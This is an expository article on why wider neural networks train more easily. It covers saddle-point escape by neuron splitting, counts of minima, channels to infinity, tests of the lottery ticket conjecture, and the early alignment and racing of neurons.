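Martinelli and colleagues call the new downhill directions "escape dimensions", defined as directions in which the Hessian at a stationary point has a negative eigenvalue. Each redundant neuron can add at most as many escape dimensions as it has parameters. They cite a 2021 result by Petzka and Sminchisescu that extends the argument to feedforward networks of any depth.

Martinelli and colleagues' main example uses a teacher with two inputs and four hidden neurons. The activation function is softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU. A student with three neurons settles at a local minimum with a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁴. They then start again from the same initial weights, but with the third neuron split into two almost equal parts (γ = ½ + 10⁻¹⁵).

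The four-neuron student starts out computing the same function as the smaller one and follows nearly the same path. Its progress slows near the loss at which the smaller network got stuck. Meanwhile, the tiny difference between the copies grows until they separate. All four neurons then converge to the teacher's weights.

The minimum that the larger network reaches depends on details such as the copies' learning rates. Each copy receives about half of the original gradient on its input weights, so the two networks' paths differ slightly. When Martinelli and colleagues raised the copies' learning rates to compensate, the larger network followed the smaller one's path, left the saddle point by another route and ended at a different minimum.

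A three-neuron student also has too few neurons to match this teacher, which partly explains its failure. In a second example, a four-neuron student got stuck even though it could have matched the teacher. Splitting one of its neurons let the resulting five-neuron student escape to a lower loss, but it then reached another bad local minimum. Martinelli and colleagues acknowledge that one cannot determine how many escape dimensions a network needs to reach zero loss.

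A point that would trap nearby runs in the small network will usually not trap them in the larger one. This is true even though ordinary training does not start with duplicated neurons, and a run may never come near one of these inherited saddle points. The larger network may still have bad minima of its own.

### Which minima disappear

In *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) tested this with a 17-neuron version of Safran and Shamir's problem. They derived exact equations for how the angles and lengths of the weight vectors change during training and solved them from 10,000 random starting points at each width. They also sorted the bad minima into families by the number of student neurons that point away from their teacher neurons. The remaining neurons compensate for these reversed neurons, which holds the arrangement in place.

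| Reversed neurons | Width 17 | Width 18 | Width 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero loss) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

About 4% of the runs at width 17 and 19% at width 18 fall outside these families. The success rates are in line with Safran and Shamir's counts. In a separate comparison of training methods in the same paper, plain gradient descent has a lower success rate at width 19, 77.5%, which rises to 99.48% when the output weights are also trained.

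Adding one neuron eliminated the family of bad minima with a single reversed neuron, as the escape account predicts. Huang and colleagues also tested the mechanism directly by placing a student at a bad minimum, nudging its weights at random and letting gradient descent continue. A student as wide as the teacher returned to the minimum, but adding an inactive neuron let it escape after even small nudges.

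However, minima with two or more reversed neurons still exist at width 18, and more runs ended at minima with four reversed neurons than at width 17. Huang and colleagues found that these minima are new arrangements involving the extra neuron, not width-17 minima with a neuron split or an inactive one added. The escape account explains why old minima become saddle points, but not why new minima should be rare.

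The shape of the loss near the solutions does not explain the improvement either, because extra neurons make the loss less regular there. Safran and colleagues proved that when student and teacher have the same width, the loss is convex around each solution. With any extra neurons, it is no longer convex there, and the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition from the previous section, on which the best-known guarantees rely, fails as well.

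### Counting saddle points and solutions

A larger network inherits stationary points from every smaller network. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021) compares the number of these points with the number of solutions, for tasks that some network of finite width can solve exactly. Suppose the smallest such network has r neurons and its solution is unique except for the order of the neurons. At width r, the solutions are r! isolated points, and adding one neuron connects them all into a single continuous set. For a two-layer network of width m, this set consists of flat pieces, called affine subspaces, each with at least m − r dimensions.

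Let G(k, m) be the number of ways to make m neurons into copies of k originals, with at least one copy of each. For example, G(3, 4) = 36. Each way gives one subspace of stationary points. If each width k from 1 to r − 1 contributes one stationary point, the sum of G(k, m) over those widths is the number of subspaces inherited from networks that are too small. Most of these subspaces consist of saddle points, although some contain stretches of minima.

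The solutions include G(r, m) subspaces of the same kind, plus a second kind in which some neurons contribute nothing to the output. A group of neurons with identical input weights has no effect if its output weights add up to zero. At a solution, all the errors are zero, so the gradient vanishes whatever input weights the group has. At an inherited saddle point, the loss is positive and most choices of input weights would give the group a nonzero gradient, so extra neurons have less freedom there.

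For a task that needs four neurons, the formulas give these numbers:

| Network width | Inherited subspaces above zero loss | Subspaces of solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 51 | 24 |
| 5 | 181 | 360 |
| 6 | 603 | 3,720 |

Martinelli and colleagues estimate that the crossover generally occurs at about 1.5 times the minimum width. They also trained student networks to copy a 30-neuron network that classifies handwritten digits, with 50 students at each width. The final losses fell into a low cluster and a high one, and wider students ended in the low cluster more often.

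This trend fits the counts, but they do not give the chance that training succeeds. That depends on basins of attraction, the sets of starting points from which training reaches each minimum. A thousand solutions with tiny basins could attract fewer runs than one bad minimum with a large basin. Martinelli and colleagues add that the count omits stationary points that do not come from smaller networks, such as the new minima that Huang and colleagues found at width 18. It is also unclear what share of the saddle points hinder gradient descent.

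*Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that basins matter. They point out that some teachers are so hard to learn that even students twice as wide rarely match them, although at that width solutions should outnumber inherited saddle points. In their own experiments, students learned most easily from teachers whose neurons point in very different directions. Success rates also rose when they increased the learning rate of the output weights or lowered that of the hidden biases. These changes alter the basins but leave the loss surface, and therefore the number of minima, the same.

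*The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues, 2026) shows that once a network is wide enough, the probability of starting within a given distance of a solution grows with its width. This comes closer to measuring the chance of starting in a solution's basin, but a network can start near a solution and still be outside its basin.

### The limit of infinitely many neurons

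At infinite width, gradient descent provably does not settle at a bad minimum. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen and, separately, Chizat and Bach developed this theory in 2018 for the mean-field limit from the previous section, in which the output is an average over the neurons. With infinitely many neurons, the distribution of their weights describes the network.

The output is linear in this distribution, so an equal mixture of two networks' neurons gives the average of their outputs. The squared error is therefore a convex function of the distribution. Convexity alone does not guarantee that training reaches a global minimum, because gradient descent can only move existing neurons and cannot create new ones elsewhere. The proofs therefore also require the starting neurons to cover all directions.

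The reason becomes clear from the quantity

g(w) = Σ rᵢ σ(w·xᵢ)

which gives the rate at which the loss changes with the output weight of a neuron whose input weights are w. If g is zero for every w, no additional neuron could improve the fit, and convexity implies that the loss is as low as it can be. Otherwise, g is nonzero for some w. If the neurons still cover all directions, one of them has input weights close to that w, and the loss falls when its output weight changes.

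Training can stop in a finite network because g is zero for each of the network's neurons, even if g is nonzero for other input weights. In the squaring example, g(w) = −w₂², where w₂ is the second input weight. This is zero for the stuck neuron, which has w = (1, 0). A new neuron with random input weights would almost certainly have a nonzero w₂, so increasing its output weight from zero would immediately lower the loss. Adding a random neuron can therefore remove the stationary point, whereas adding a copy of the stuck neuron turns that point into a saddle point.

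Huang and colleagues describe these infinite-width results as "largely non-quantitative". The results don't establish how many neurons are enough, and they don't rule out bad minima at any finite width.

### Bad minima and slow regions in wide networks

Wide networks can still have bad local minima. *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (2020) describes such minima in sigmoid networks of any width that take a single number as input. For any three or more distinct training inputs, some targets give the training loss a bad local minimum. *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* (2019) proves a broader result for networks with at least as many hidden neurons as training examples. For typical inputs, the targets that produce bad minima form a set of positive measure, so these minima do not require exact coincidences in the data.

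These proofs show that bad minima exist without showing that training often reaches them. The ReLU example in the first section has bad minima at every width, but a wide network rarely starts where it would get stuck in one.

Saddle points can also delay training without stopping it. In the squaring example, the distance between the two copies grows in proportion to eᵗ under gradient flow. If each copy starts 0.001 from the stationary point, it takes 4.6 units of time to get 0.1 away. If it starts 10⁻¹⁵ away, it takes 32 units. If the downward curvature were 100 times weaker, both times would be 100 times longer.

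A flat stretch containing both minima and saddle points can cause longer delays. Fukumizu and Amari started a three-neuron network close to such a stretch and updated its weights after every example. The error barely changed for about 50,000 passes through the data and then dropped suddenly. They explain that the noisy updates push the network back and forth along the stretch until it happens to reach the part made of saddle points.

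Extra neurons can also slow training. Huang and colleagues repeated their experiment with student weight vectors of fixed length. The success rate rose from 14% at width 17 to 58% at width 18, but at width 19 training failed to converge within 12 million steps. They attribute the slowdown to saddle points near mixtures of the different families of minima.

Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues found another kind of slow region, which they call a channel to infinity, where the input weights of two neurons become more and more alike while their output weights grow without limit in opposite directions. The loss keeps falling along the channel, but extremely slowly. The channel eventually runs parallel to a line of stationary points produced by splitting a neuron.

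The two neurons together compute something neither could compute alone. Suppose there is one input x, the input weights are w + 0.01 and w − 0.01, and the output weights are 50 and −50. The combined output is then close to xσ′(wx), because the scaled difference between the two activations approximates a derivative. For softplus neurons, σ′ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so the pair multiplies the input by a smooth gate.

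Halving the distance between the two neurons makes the slope along the channel about eight times smaller and the curvature across it four times larger. Gradient descent with step size η becomes unstable when the curvature exceeds 2/η, so it stalls partway along the channel. The stopping point looks like an ordinary flat minimum unless someone examines the individual weights.

Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues trained networks with biases from standard random weights, and a substantial fraction of runs reached channels on every data set they tried. Rougher target functions led to more channels. The final losses in the channels were similar to those at ordinary minima, and in one small example the best possible solution lay at the end of a channel. A run that seems stuck may therefore still be making progress, and the solution it has reached is not necessarily poor.

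### Symmetries and the speed of training

Splitting a neuron also changes the curvature around a solution, which affects how fast training converges. In a network with zero loss, a neuron can be split into two copies that each keep its input weights and take half its output weight. A step on the output weights then changes the network's output through both copies, while each input weight has half its former effect. Sareen and colleagues show that the nonzero eigenvalues of the new Hessian are those of the old Hessian after a rescaling that doubles the curvature for the output weight and halves it for each input weight.

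Suppose the curvature was 8 for an input weight and 2 for the output weight, with no interaction between them. Gradient descent with the largest step size that is stable for the input weight then learns the output weight slowly. After the split, both curvatures are 4, and gradient descent can move equally fast in both directions. If the curvature was instead 2 for the input weight and 8 for the output weight, the same split would change them to 1 and 16 and slow training. With ReLU neurons, we can split the input weights instead and copy the output weight, which has the opposite effect on the curvatures. Neither split helps much if the directions of high and low curvature each mix many weights.

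The theorem shows that wider networks have better-conditioned versions of some solutions, meaning versions with more equal curvatures, but not that gradient descent finds them. Sareen and colleagues also note that training rarely starts from an exactly split network. Still, in their experiments with small fully connected networks, convolutional networks and transformers (the architecture behind language models), wider networks converged faster, as predicted, and reached solutions with a lower maximum curvature and a smaller ratio of largest to smallest curvature.

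## The lottery-ticket account and its tests

According to the lottery-ticket account, extra neurons help because a larger network is more likely to contain a small subnetwork that happens to have good starting weights. The saddle-point explanation instead attributes the benefit to the shape of the loss surface.

The idea comes from research on pruning, which removes weights from a trained network to reduce the computation it needs. Engineers had long known they could remove 90% of a trained network's weights with little loss of accuracy. But when they retrained the pruned network from new random weights, it usually did worse than the original. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) found that the pruned network could match the original if it started from the right weights.

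### Iterative magnitude pruning

Their procedure is now known as iterative magnitude pruning:

1. Give a network random starting weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove a fraction of the remaining weights, typically the 20% with the smallest absolute values, by fixing them at zero.
4. Reset every other weight to its saved starting value.
5. Train the smaller network, then repeat from step 3.

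Suppose four weights start at 0.4, −0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, and training moves them to 1.2, −0.05, −0.9 and 0.2. Removing the two with the smallest trained magnitudes leaves the first and third, which return to their starting values of 0.4 and 0.1. If each round removes 20% of the remaining weights, a share of 0.8ⁿ is left after n rounds, which is 21% after seven rounds and 3.5% after 15. Each round needs a full training run, so the procedure takes far more computation than training the original network.

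Frankle and Carbin call the remaining subnetwork a winning ticket if, trained alone, it matches the original's test accuracy in at most the same number of steps. They found winning tickets in a fully connected network trained on MNIST and in three small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. They measured training speed by the step at which the loss on held-out examples was lowest:

| Network | Weights | Best speed-up (weights left) | Best gain in test accuracy (weights left) |
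|---|---|---|---|
| Lenet, MNIST | 266,000 | 1.6 times (21%) | 0.3 points (13.5%) |
| Conv-2, CIFAR-10 | 4.3 million | 3.5 times (8.8%) | 3.4 points (4.6%) |
| Conv-4, CIFAR-10 | 2.4 million | 3.5 times (9.2%) | 3.5 points (11.1%) |
| Conv-6, CIFAR-10 | 1.7 million | 2.5 times (15.1%) | 3.3 points (26.4%) |

As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept each ticket's connections but drew new random weights for them. With 21% of Lenet's weights left, the original ticket learned 2.5 times as fast as the reinitialized one and was half a percentage point more accurate. The reinitialized networks began to lose accuracy at about that size, but the tickets did not until only 2.9% of the weights were left. The pattern of connections alone therefore does not explain the tickets' success.

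These comparisons mostly concern speed and accuracy on new data. On MNIST, the reinitialized networks also reached 100% training accuracy with as few as 5% of the weights (about 13,000) remaining. The tickets stayed close to 100% down to 2%. So this network could fit the training data without lucky starting weights, except perhaps at the smallest sizes.

Lucky starting weights also made little difference in a larger network after moderate pruning. Frankle and Carbin confirmed a finding by Zhuang Liu and colleagues that VGG-19 can lose 80% of its 20 million weights, start again from new random values and still match its original accuracy on CIFAR-10. The starting values mattered only after heavier pruning. The smallest winning tickets kept 1.5% of the weights, about 300,000, which is still six for every training image.

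### The hypothesis and the conjecture

The lottery ticket hypothesis is that large, randomly initialized networks contain subnetworks called winning tickets. Frankle and Carbin tested the hypothesis and found winning tickets. They then conjectured that SGD finds and trains a well-initialized subset of the weights. This lottery ticket conjecture, which they called "untested", would explain why large networks are easier to train, since they contain more subnetworks that could be winning tickets.

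The pruning experiments start with a large network that has already trained successfully and show that part of it could have succeeded alone. They do not test whether the large network succeeded because it contained that part. It might have succeeded for another reason, such as an easier loss surface. Frankle and Carbin left open whether a winning ticket is necessary or sufficient for the full network to train.

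Later authors often treated the conjecture as established. Martinelli and colleagues collected more than 30 passages that use lottery tickets to explain the success of large networks. The passages come from papers, blog posts and lecture slides, and some present the explanation as a finding.

### Resetting to an early point in training

Frankle and Carbin had trouble finding winning tickets in deeper networks. At the usual learning rate, pruned versions of VGG-19 and of a 20-layer residual network did no better than reinitialized ones. They found tickets only when they used a lower learning rate or raised it gradually from zero.

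Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found another remedy, now called rewinding. Instead of resetting the remaining weights to their starting values, they reset them to the values that the full network had reached early in training. The table shows how far tickets fell short of the full network's test accuracy when reset to the start, and roughly when resetting began to work:

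| Network | Shortfall, reset to start | Shortfall, new random weights | Resetting works from |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.1 points | 0.8 points | the start |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 3.2 points | 2.9 points | 0.8% of training |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 2.8 points | 2.7 points | 1.6% of training |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2.4 points | 2.7 points | 5.5% of training |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 2.4 points | 2.6 points | 3.5% of training |

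In the four larger networks, the original starting weights were no better than new random ones. Rewinding also helped the pruned networks fit their training data. The pruned ResNet-20 and VGG-16 reached zero training error when their weights were reset to values from late enough in training, but not when they were reset to their original starting values. This is more direct evidence about optimization than the MNIST results, because whether networks with the same connections could fit the data depended on their starting weights.

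To find out what changes early in training, Frankle and colleagues trained two copies of a network from the same weights, with the examples in different random orders, then mixed the two sets of final weights in varying proportions. If the error stays low for every mixture, the order of the examples no longer affects which region of solutions training reaches. At these high levels of pruning, tickets matched the full network only when they passed this test. ResNet-20 tickets reset to their initial weights failed, with mixtures little better than guessing, while those reset to their weights at step 500 of 63,000 passed.

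By step 500, the weights are no longer a random draw, so Frankle and colleagues do not call the rewound subnetworks winning tickets. A defender of the conjecture could reply that 500 steps is a small part of training, and that the same networks do contain winning tickets at the start when trained with a lower learning rate. Iterative magnitude pruning may also miss tickets that exist. But the conjecture depends on some subnetworks having lucky starting weights, and the procedure did not find any in these networks at their standard settings.

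Later attempts to find tickets at the start have not changed this. *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* reports that pruning works after the full network has trained for a few hundred steps, even on a small random part of the data, but not before any training. Arora and Teuscher (2025), in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, report that popular methods for pruning at the start fail a basic check, because shuffling the chosen connections within each layer does not make the result worse. These methods seem to find how many weights each layer needs, but not which ones. Their own method takes much less computation than iterative magnitude pruning and is nearly as accurate, but it too starts from the weights at step 3,000.

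### Tickets relearn the pruned solution

Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, asked why tickets train well. They first checked whether tickets have larger gradients, which would let the loss fall faster at the start, but found that the gradients were as small as those of randomly initialized sparse networks.

They then compared the tickets with the pruned solution, the trained and pruned network that determines which weights a ticket keeps. In a small convolutional network on MNIST with 95% of its weights removed, tickets started at a distance of 13.6 from the pruned solution, and random starting weights at 17.5. After training, the randomly started networks were more than three times as far from it as the tickets were. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet with 80% of the weights removed, rewound tickets ended at a distance of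 39, and randomly started networks at 216.

The loss along a straight line from a trained ticket to the pruned solution had no barrier. The line from a randomly started network did have one, which suggests that this network had ended in a different basin. The tickets' predictions also resembled those of the pruned solution:

| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, 80% of weights removed | Test accuracy | Images on which its answer differs from the pruned solution's |
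|---|---|---|
| Trained from a ticket | 75.7% | 9.4% |
| Trained from random weights | 71.2% | 20.3% |
| Pruned from a separately trained full network | 75.7% | 16.2% |

A ticket's predictions match those of its own pruned solution much more closely than another equally accurate network's do. Evci and colleagues conclude that tickets succeed by relearning a solution that the full network already found. This also explains why, in other researchers' experiments, tickets still worked when their starting weights were reduced to their signs but did worse when the weights were shuffled. Keeping only the signs may leave a ticket in the same basin, while shuffling probably moves it out.

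If so, a ticket's success is poor evidence about why the full network trained well, because the choice of weights already contains information about where the full network's training ended.

The same experiments show a problem with the reinitialization control. Standard random weights have a scale suited to a full layer, so a neuron that has lost most of its inputs produces too weak a signal. Sparse versions of the MNIST network with standard random weights averaged 63% test accuracy, with very large differences between runs. When Evci and colleagues adjusted the scale to each neuron's remaining inputs, the average rose to 97.7%, close to the tickets' 98.3%. Most of the winning tickets' apparent advantage in that network therefore came from the scale of the random weights they were compared with. The adjustment did not change the final accuracy of ResNet-50, which rescales its signals at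 each layer.

*How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks* (2021) describes tickets geometrically. Removing weights confines training to a subspace of the parameter space. If the subspace is chosen at random instead, training succeeds only when it has more than a certain number of dimensions, and the change from failure to success is sharp.

Suppose the parameter space has three dimensions and the solutions form a line. A random plane through the starting point almost always crosses that line, but a random line through the same point almost always misses it. Someone who knows where the solutions are can choose a line that hits one. Iterative magnitude pruning uses information about their location from the trained network, so it can find a small subspace that works where a random one of the same size would fail.

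### Good subnetworks without training

A separate claim, the strong lottery ticket hypothesis, is that a large random network contains subnetworks that perform well without training. Ramanujan and colleagues found such subnetworks in practice. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) then proved that, for any target ReLU network with bounded weights, a sufficiently wide random network with twice the depth will, with high probability, contain a subnetwork that computes nearly the same function.

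The proof approximates each target weight using random ones. For example, suppose we need a weight of 0.37 to within 0.01. A random number between −1 and 1 has a 1% chance of being close enough, so we would need about 100 to expect one that works. For a whole network, this approach requires a width that grows as a high power of the target network's width.

Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, reduced the width required of the random network by approximating each target weight with a sum of several random numbers. If the target weight is 0.37, for example, ten random numbers have 1,024 subsets, and on average about six of these sum to within 0.01 of it. Each additional random number doubles the number of subsets, so the quantity needed grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. Pensia and colleagues proved that a random network needs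 to be wider than its target only by a logarithmic factor, and that for two-layer networks no pruning method can do much better.

Here a combinatorial number of subnetworks does help, because we can search through them and keep the best. But the search is hard. Malach and colleagues point out that a fast method that always found the best subnetwork would also solve training problems believed to be intractable in the worst case.

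Neither proof involves gradient descent, so neither explains why training succeeds. Pensia and colleagues' result covers every target network of a given size at once, so a random network that contains a good classifier of handwritten digits also contains subnetworks that get nearly every digit wrong. The existence of a good subnetwork is therefore weak evidence about which function training will reach.

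### What the causal argument assumes

To explain why wide networks train well, the conjecture needs more than the existence of winning tickets. Martinelli and colleagues identify three assumptions behind the usual argument:

- **Sufficiency:** if a subnetwork would succeed when trained alone, the full network containing it succeeds too.
- **Independence:** whether one subnetwork succeeds does not affect the chances of the others.
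- **Scaling:** the chance of success grows with the number of subnetworks, which rises combinatorially with width.

Suppose a task needs four neurons, and a four-neuron network fails to learn it 90% of the time. There are 70 ways to choose four neurons out of eight, so an eight-neuron network contains 70 such subnetworks. If the larger network fails only when all of them fail, and they fail independently, the lottery-ticket account predicts that doubling the width cuts the failure rate from 90% to 0.9⁷⁰, or about 0.06%.

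Subnetworks can also differ in their individual connections, as pruned tickets do. With two inputs and one output, each neuron has three connections, and there are about 2.7 million ways to choose 12 of the 24 connections. The predicted failure rate is then practically zero.

On this view, training a wide network amounts to training many small networks in parallel and keeping the best. But the small networks share neurons, and training adjusts all of them using the same errors, which depend on the whole network's output.

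### Adding neurons to a winning ticket

Martinelli and colleagues tested sufficiency with a teacher that has two inputs and four ReLU neurons. They trained four-neuron students from 100 random starting points, and seven reached essentially zero loss. They treated these seven starting points as winning tickets. They then added one to three neurons with random weights to each ticket, trying 30 random draws at each size, and trained the whole network.

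With one added neuron, only about 65% of the runs succeeded. That rate may not be typical, because all the runs come from seven tickets and a single teacher, but the failures still show that a winning ticket does not guarantee success.

A small example shows how an added neuron can ruin a ticket. A network with one neuron, max(0, wx), has to output 1 at x = 1 and 2 at x = 2. Starting from w = 0.5, gradient descent moves w to 1 and fits both examples. Suppose the network also has a second neuron, max(0, vx + 3), with its bias fixed at 3 and v starting at 0. Starting again from w = 0.5, the outputs are 3.5 and 4, which are too high, so gradient descent lowers w and v at the same rate.

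When w passes zero, the first neuron switches off for both examples and stays off. The second neuron settles at v = −0.8, with outputs of 2.2 and 1.4 and a loss of 0.9. The larger network still has a perfect solution, with w at 1 and v at −3 or lower, which keeps the second neuron off. Training doesn't reach it because the second neuron's early error pushes w away from 1.

As Martinelli and colleagues explain, the ticket has to learn the task while the rest of the network moves to a state in which it has no effect. Pruning after training selects for both conditions, because it removes weights that ended near zero and the later training run confirms that the remaining weights can learn the task alone. The conjecture keeps only the condition that the ticket can learn alone, so the hypothesis can be right about pruned networks while the conjecture is wrong about full ones.

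### Regrowing pruned connections

The same authors ran a related test on Conv-6, the deepest of the three small convolutional networks in Frankle and Carbin's CIFAR-10 experiments. They found tickets by iterative magnitude pruning and then restored some of the removed connections. They chose the restored weights adversarially, so that the first gradient on the ticket's own weights pointed as nearly as possible opposite to the gradient the ticket would have had alone. They then trained the network normally.

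The restored connections lowered test accuracy at nearly every level of pruning. Only the most heavily pruned tickets improved, probably because of the extra capacity. But when Martinelli and colleagues gave the restored connections ordinary random weights, the tickets did as well as before or slightly better.

Martinelli and colleagues argue that one counterexample refutes sufficiency as a general rule. They are right, but the counterexample does little to weaken a probabilistic version of the conjecture, because networks start from random weights, and random surrounding weights did not harm these tickets. The test also measured accuracy on new images, so it does not show that the adversarial weights kept the network from fitting its training data. The experiment with seven tickets is stronger evidence on both points because it used random neurons and measured training loss.

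### How fast failures decline with width

To test how the failure rate changes with width, Martinelli and colleagues trained students with four, five, six and seven neurons on a different four-neuron teacher, using 4,000 random starting points at each width. They treated the failure rate at width four as that of a single subnetwork and used it to calculate the rates the lottery argument predicts for the wider students. Wider students failed less often, but the failure rate fell far more slowly than predicted, whether subnetworks were counted as groups of neurons or as groups of connections.

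One reason is that the subnetworks overlap. At width seven there are 35 groups of four neurons, but any two of them share at least one neuron, so a badly placed neuron affects many groups. The experiment rules out treating these groups as independent draws, but extra neurons might still improve the odds of a good start in other ways.

In an appendix, Martinelli and colleagues consider two other counting rules, under which the predicted failure rate falls more slowly as width grows. One counts only groups that share no neurons. In the example with a 90% failure rate at width four, eight neurons make two such groups, so the predicted failure rate is 0.9², or 81%. The other rule treats each neuron as an independent draw that either succeeds or fails, and the network succeeds if at least four neurons do. A 10% success rate at width four implies that each neuron succeeds 56% of the time, so an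 eight-neuron network fails 24% of the time.

Their measured failure rates lie between the predictions of these two rules. A supporter of the lottery account could take this to mean that it needs only a better definition of a ticket. Martinelli and colleagues leave that possibility open, though they note that they found no earlier use of either definition.

Safran and Shamir's teacher-student results from the first section provide another check, because they include failure rates at equal width and with one extra neuron. The predictions below apply the two formulas to their figures:

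| Teacher neurons | Failures at equal width | One extra neuron, predicted by counting all subnetworks | One extra neuron, predicted by independent neurons | One extra neuron, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.001% | 7% | 0.1% |
| 14 | 73.6% | 1% | 40% | 5.5% |
| 16 | 85.1% | 6% | 58% | 18% |
| 18 | 90% | 14% | 68% | 36.9% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 26% | 77% | 49.1% |

Counting all subnetworks again overestimates how often training succeeds. The rule of independent neurons underestimates it here, though it overestimated it in Martinelli and colleagues' experiment. The underestimate is larger with two extra neurons. For the 18-neuron teacher, the rule predicts that training would still fail 44% of the time, but Safran and Shamir saw no failures in 1,000 runs.

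The benefit of an extra neuron therefore depends on the task, and neither rule can predict it from the smallest network's failure rate. The escape account has no formula for this benefit either, but it does not require the benefit to follow a fixed counting rule.

### Smaller tickets

These tests do not rule out the more modest claim that extra neurons make a good starting arrangement more likely. *Tilting the Odds at the Lottery* (2024) gives an example in which a network has to separate two classes of points in four clusters, one in each quadrant of a plane. Four neurons are enough if their starting weights point into four different quadrants. If each neuron is equally likely to point into any quadrant, four neurons cover all four quadrants 9% of the time, and ten cover them 78% of the time.

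If training required only that the neurons cover the quadrants, sufficiency would hold exactly, but the usual count would still badly underestimate the failure rate. Ten neurons contain 210 groups of four. If each group failed independently 91% of the time, the whole network would fail about once in a billion runs. The true figure is 22%, because the groups share neurons and the network makes only ten independent draws.

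In this example it makes more sense to treat each neuron as a ticket. *Feature Purification* (2020) studies a network that has to learn d separate features. It proves that slightly more than d neurons (at least d^1.001) are enough for every feature to have at least one neuron whose random starting weights favor it enough for that neuron to learn it.

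## Neurons that start well placed outgrow the rest

If single neurons are the tickets, then on the race account their starting directions determine which of them win. Neurons that start near a useful direction grow sooner, fit the data first and leave little error for the rest to correct. Luck still matters, but the account doesn't depend on lucky subnetworks. It applies to networks whose weights start small and then change a great deal, unlike those in the lazy regime.

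### Neurons turn before they grow

Suppose a ReLU neuron has input weights w and output weight a, with the bias again treated as a weight on a constant input. While all the weights are small, the network's output is close to zero, so each error stays close to −yᵢ. Gradient flow then gives

dw/dt = aD and da/dt = w·D

where D is the sum of yᵢxᵢ over the examples that switch the neuron on. If a is positive and equal to the length of w, the angle δ between w and D changes along with that length as follows:

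dδ/dt = −‖D‖ sin δ and d‖w‖/dt = ‖D‖ cos δ ‖w‖

The neuron's size does not appear in the first equation, so a tiny neuron turns as fast as a large one. But a tiny neuron takes longer to grow than to turn. If ‖D‖ is 1, a neuron that starts 60° from D gets within 5° of it in 2.6 units of time, while even a perfectly aligned neuron needs 6.9 units to grow from size 0.001 to 1. Most neurons therefore settle on a direction before the loss has fallen noticeably.

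*Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) proves a precise version of this for data that meet certain technical conditions. If the starting weights are small enough, almost every neuron soon points along one of a few directions or outputs zero on every example, while all the weights are still small. Most earlier studies that follow training from start to finish involve only one or two such directions.

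*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes the rest of training as a cycle. Small neurons turn and grow independently, because none of them is large enough to affect the errors. The first one to become large joins the active neurons, which together reduce the loss until it levels off. The small neurons then turn toward new directions set by the remaining errors, and the cycle repeats, so the loss falls in steps. Kunin and colleagues prove that this description becomes exact for one simple kind of linear network as the starting weights shrink to zero, but they have no general proof.

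Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022) called the early phase "silent alignment" because it happens before the loss drops. *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race* (Pinson, 2026) argues that the phase is not completely silent, because well-placed neurons already grow while others are still turning.

### Alignment, unlocking and racing

Pinson studies a network with one hidden ReLU layer and two outputs, one for each of two classes. For each neuron, she adds up the examples that switch it on, weighting each by its current error and giving the two classes opposite signs, and divides by the number of training examples. The result, γ, plays the role of D but shrinks as the errors do. Write a for the length of the neuron's output weights. Once those weights favor one class, her equations amount to

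d‖w‖/dt = a‖γ‖ cos δ, da/dt = ‖w‖‖γ‖ cos δ and dδ/dt = −(a/‖w‖)‖γ‖ sin δ

where δ is now the angle between w and γ, and the unit of time absorbs the learning rate.

Pinson draws three principles from these dynamics, the first of which she calls mutual alignment. A neuron's output weights come to favor whichever class activates it more strongly, and its input weights turn toward γ. Neurons that start in similar directions respond to similar examples, so they have similar γ and converge on a shared direction.

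Her second principle, unlocking, comes from the cosine in the growth equations. A neuron at right angles to γ turns without growing, and it grows faster as the angle shrinks.

The third principle is racing. Neurons in an aligned group have the same γ. As the first neurons grow, they reduce the errors, which shrinks γ and slows the whole group's growth. Neurons that align late therefore tend to stay small.

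### How large a head start becomes

Pinson measures a neuron's strength by the product a‖w‖. If a and ‖w‖ are equal and the angle δ between w and γ hardly changes, the strength grows as e^(2‖γ‖t cos δ). (Her main text omits the factor of 2, but it follows from her appendix.) Suppose two neurons start with equal strength at 30° and 60° from γ, with ‖γ‖ = 1. After four units of time, the first has grown by a factor of about 1,020 and the second by a factor of about 55, so the first is about 19 times as strong as the second.

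However, the angles would not stay fixed that long. Under the same equations, the second neuron would be only about 1° from γ by then. If the neurons can turn while γ stays constant, the exact solution gives a ratio that levels off at ((1 + cos 30°)/(1 + cos 60°))², or about 1.5.

A neuron's starting angle matters much more when its output weights begin far smaller than its input weights. In Pinson's image experiments, each neuron has 1,024 input weights and two output weights with the same random spread, so its input weight vector starts about 23 times as long as its output weight vector. If the output weights start at zero, then in the exact solution a neuron's eventual strength is proportional to the squared cosine of its starting angle from γ. A neuron that starts 78° from γ therefore becomes about 16 times as strong as one that starts at 87°.

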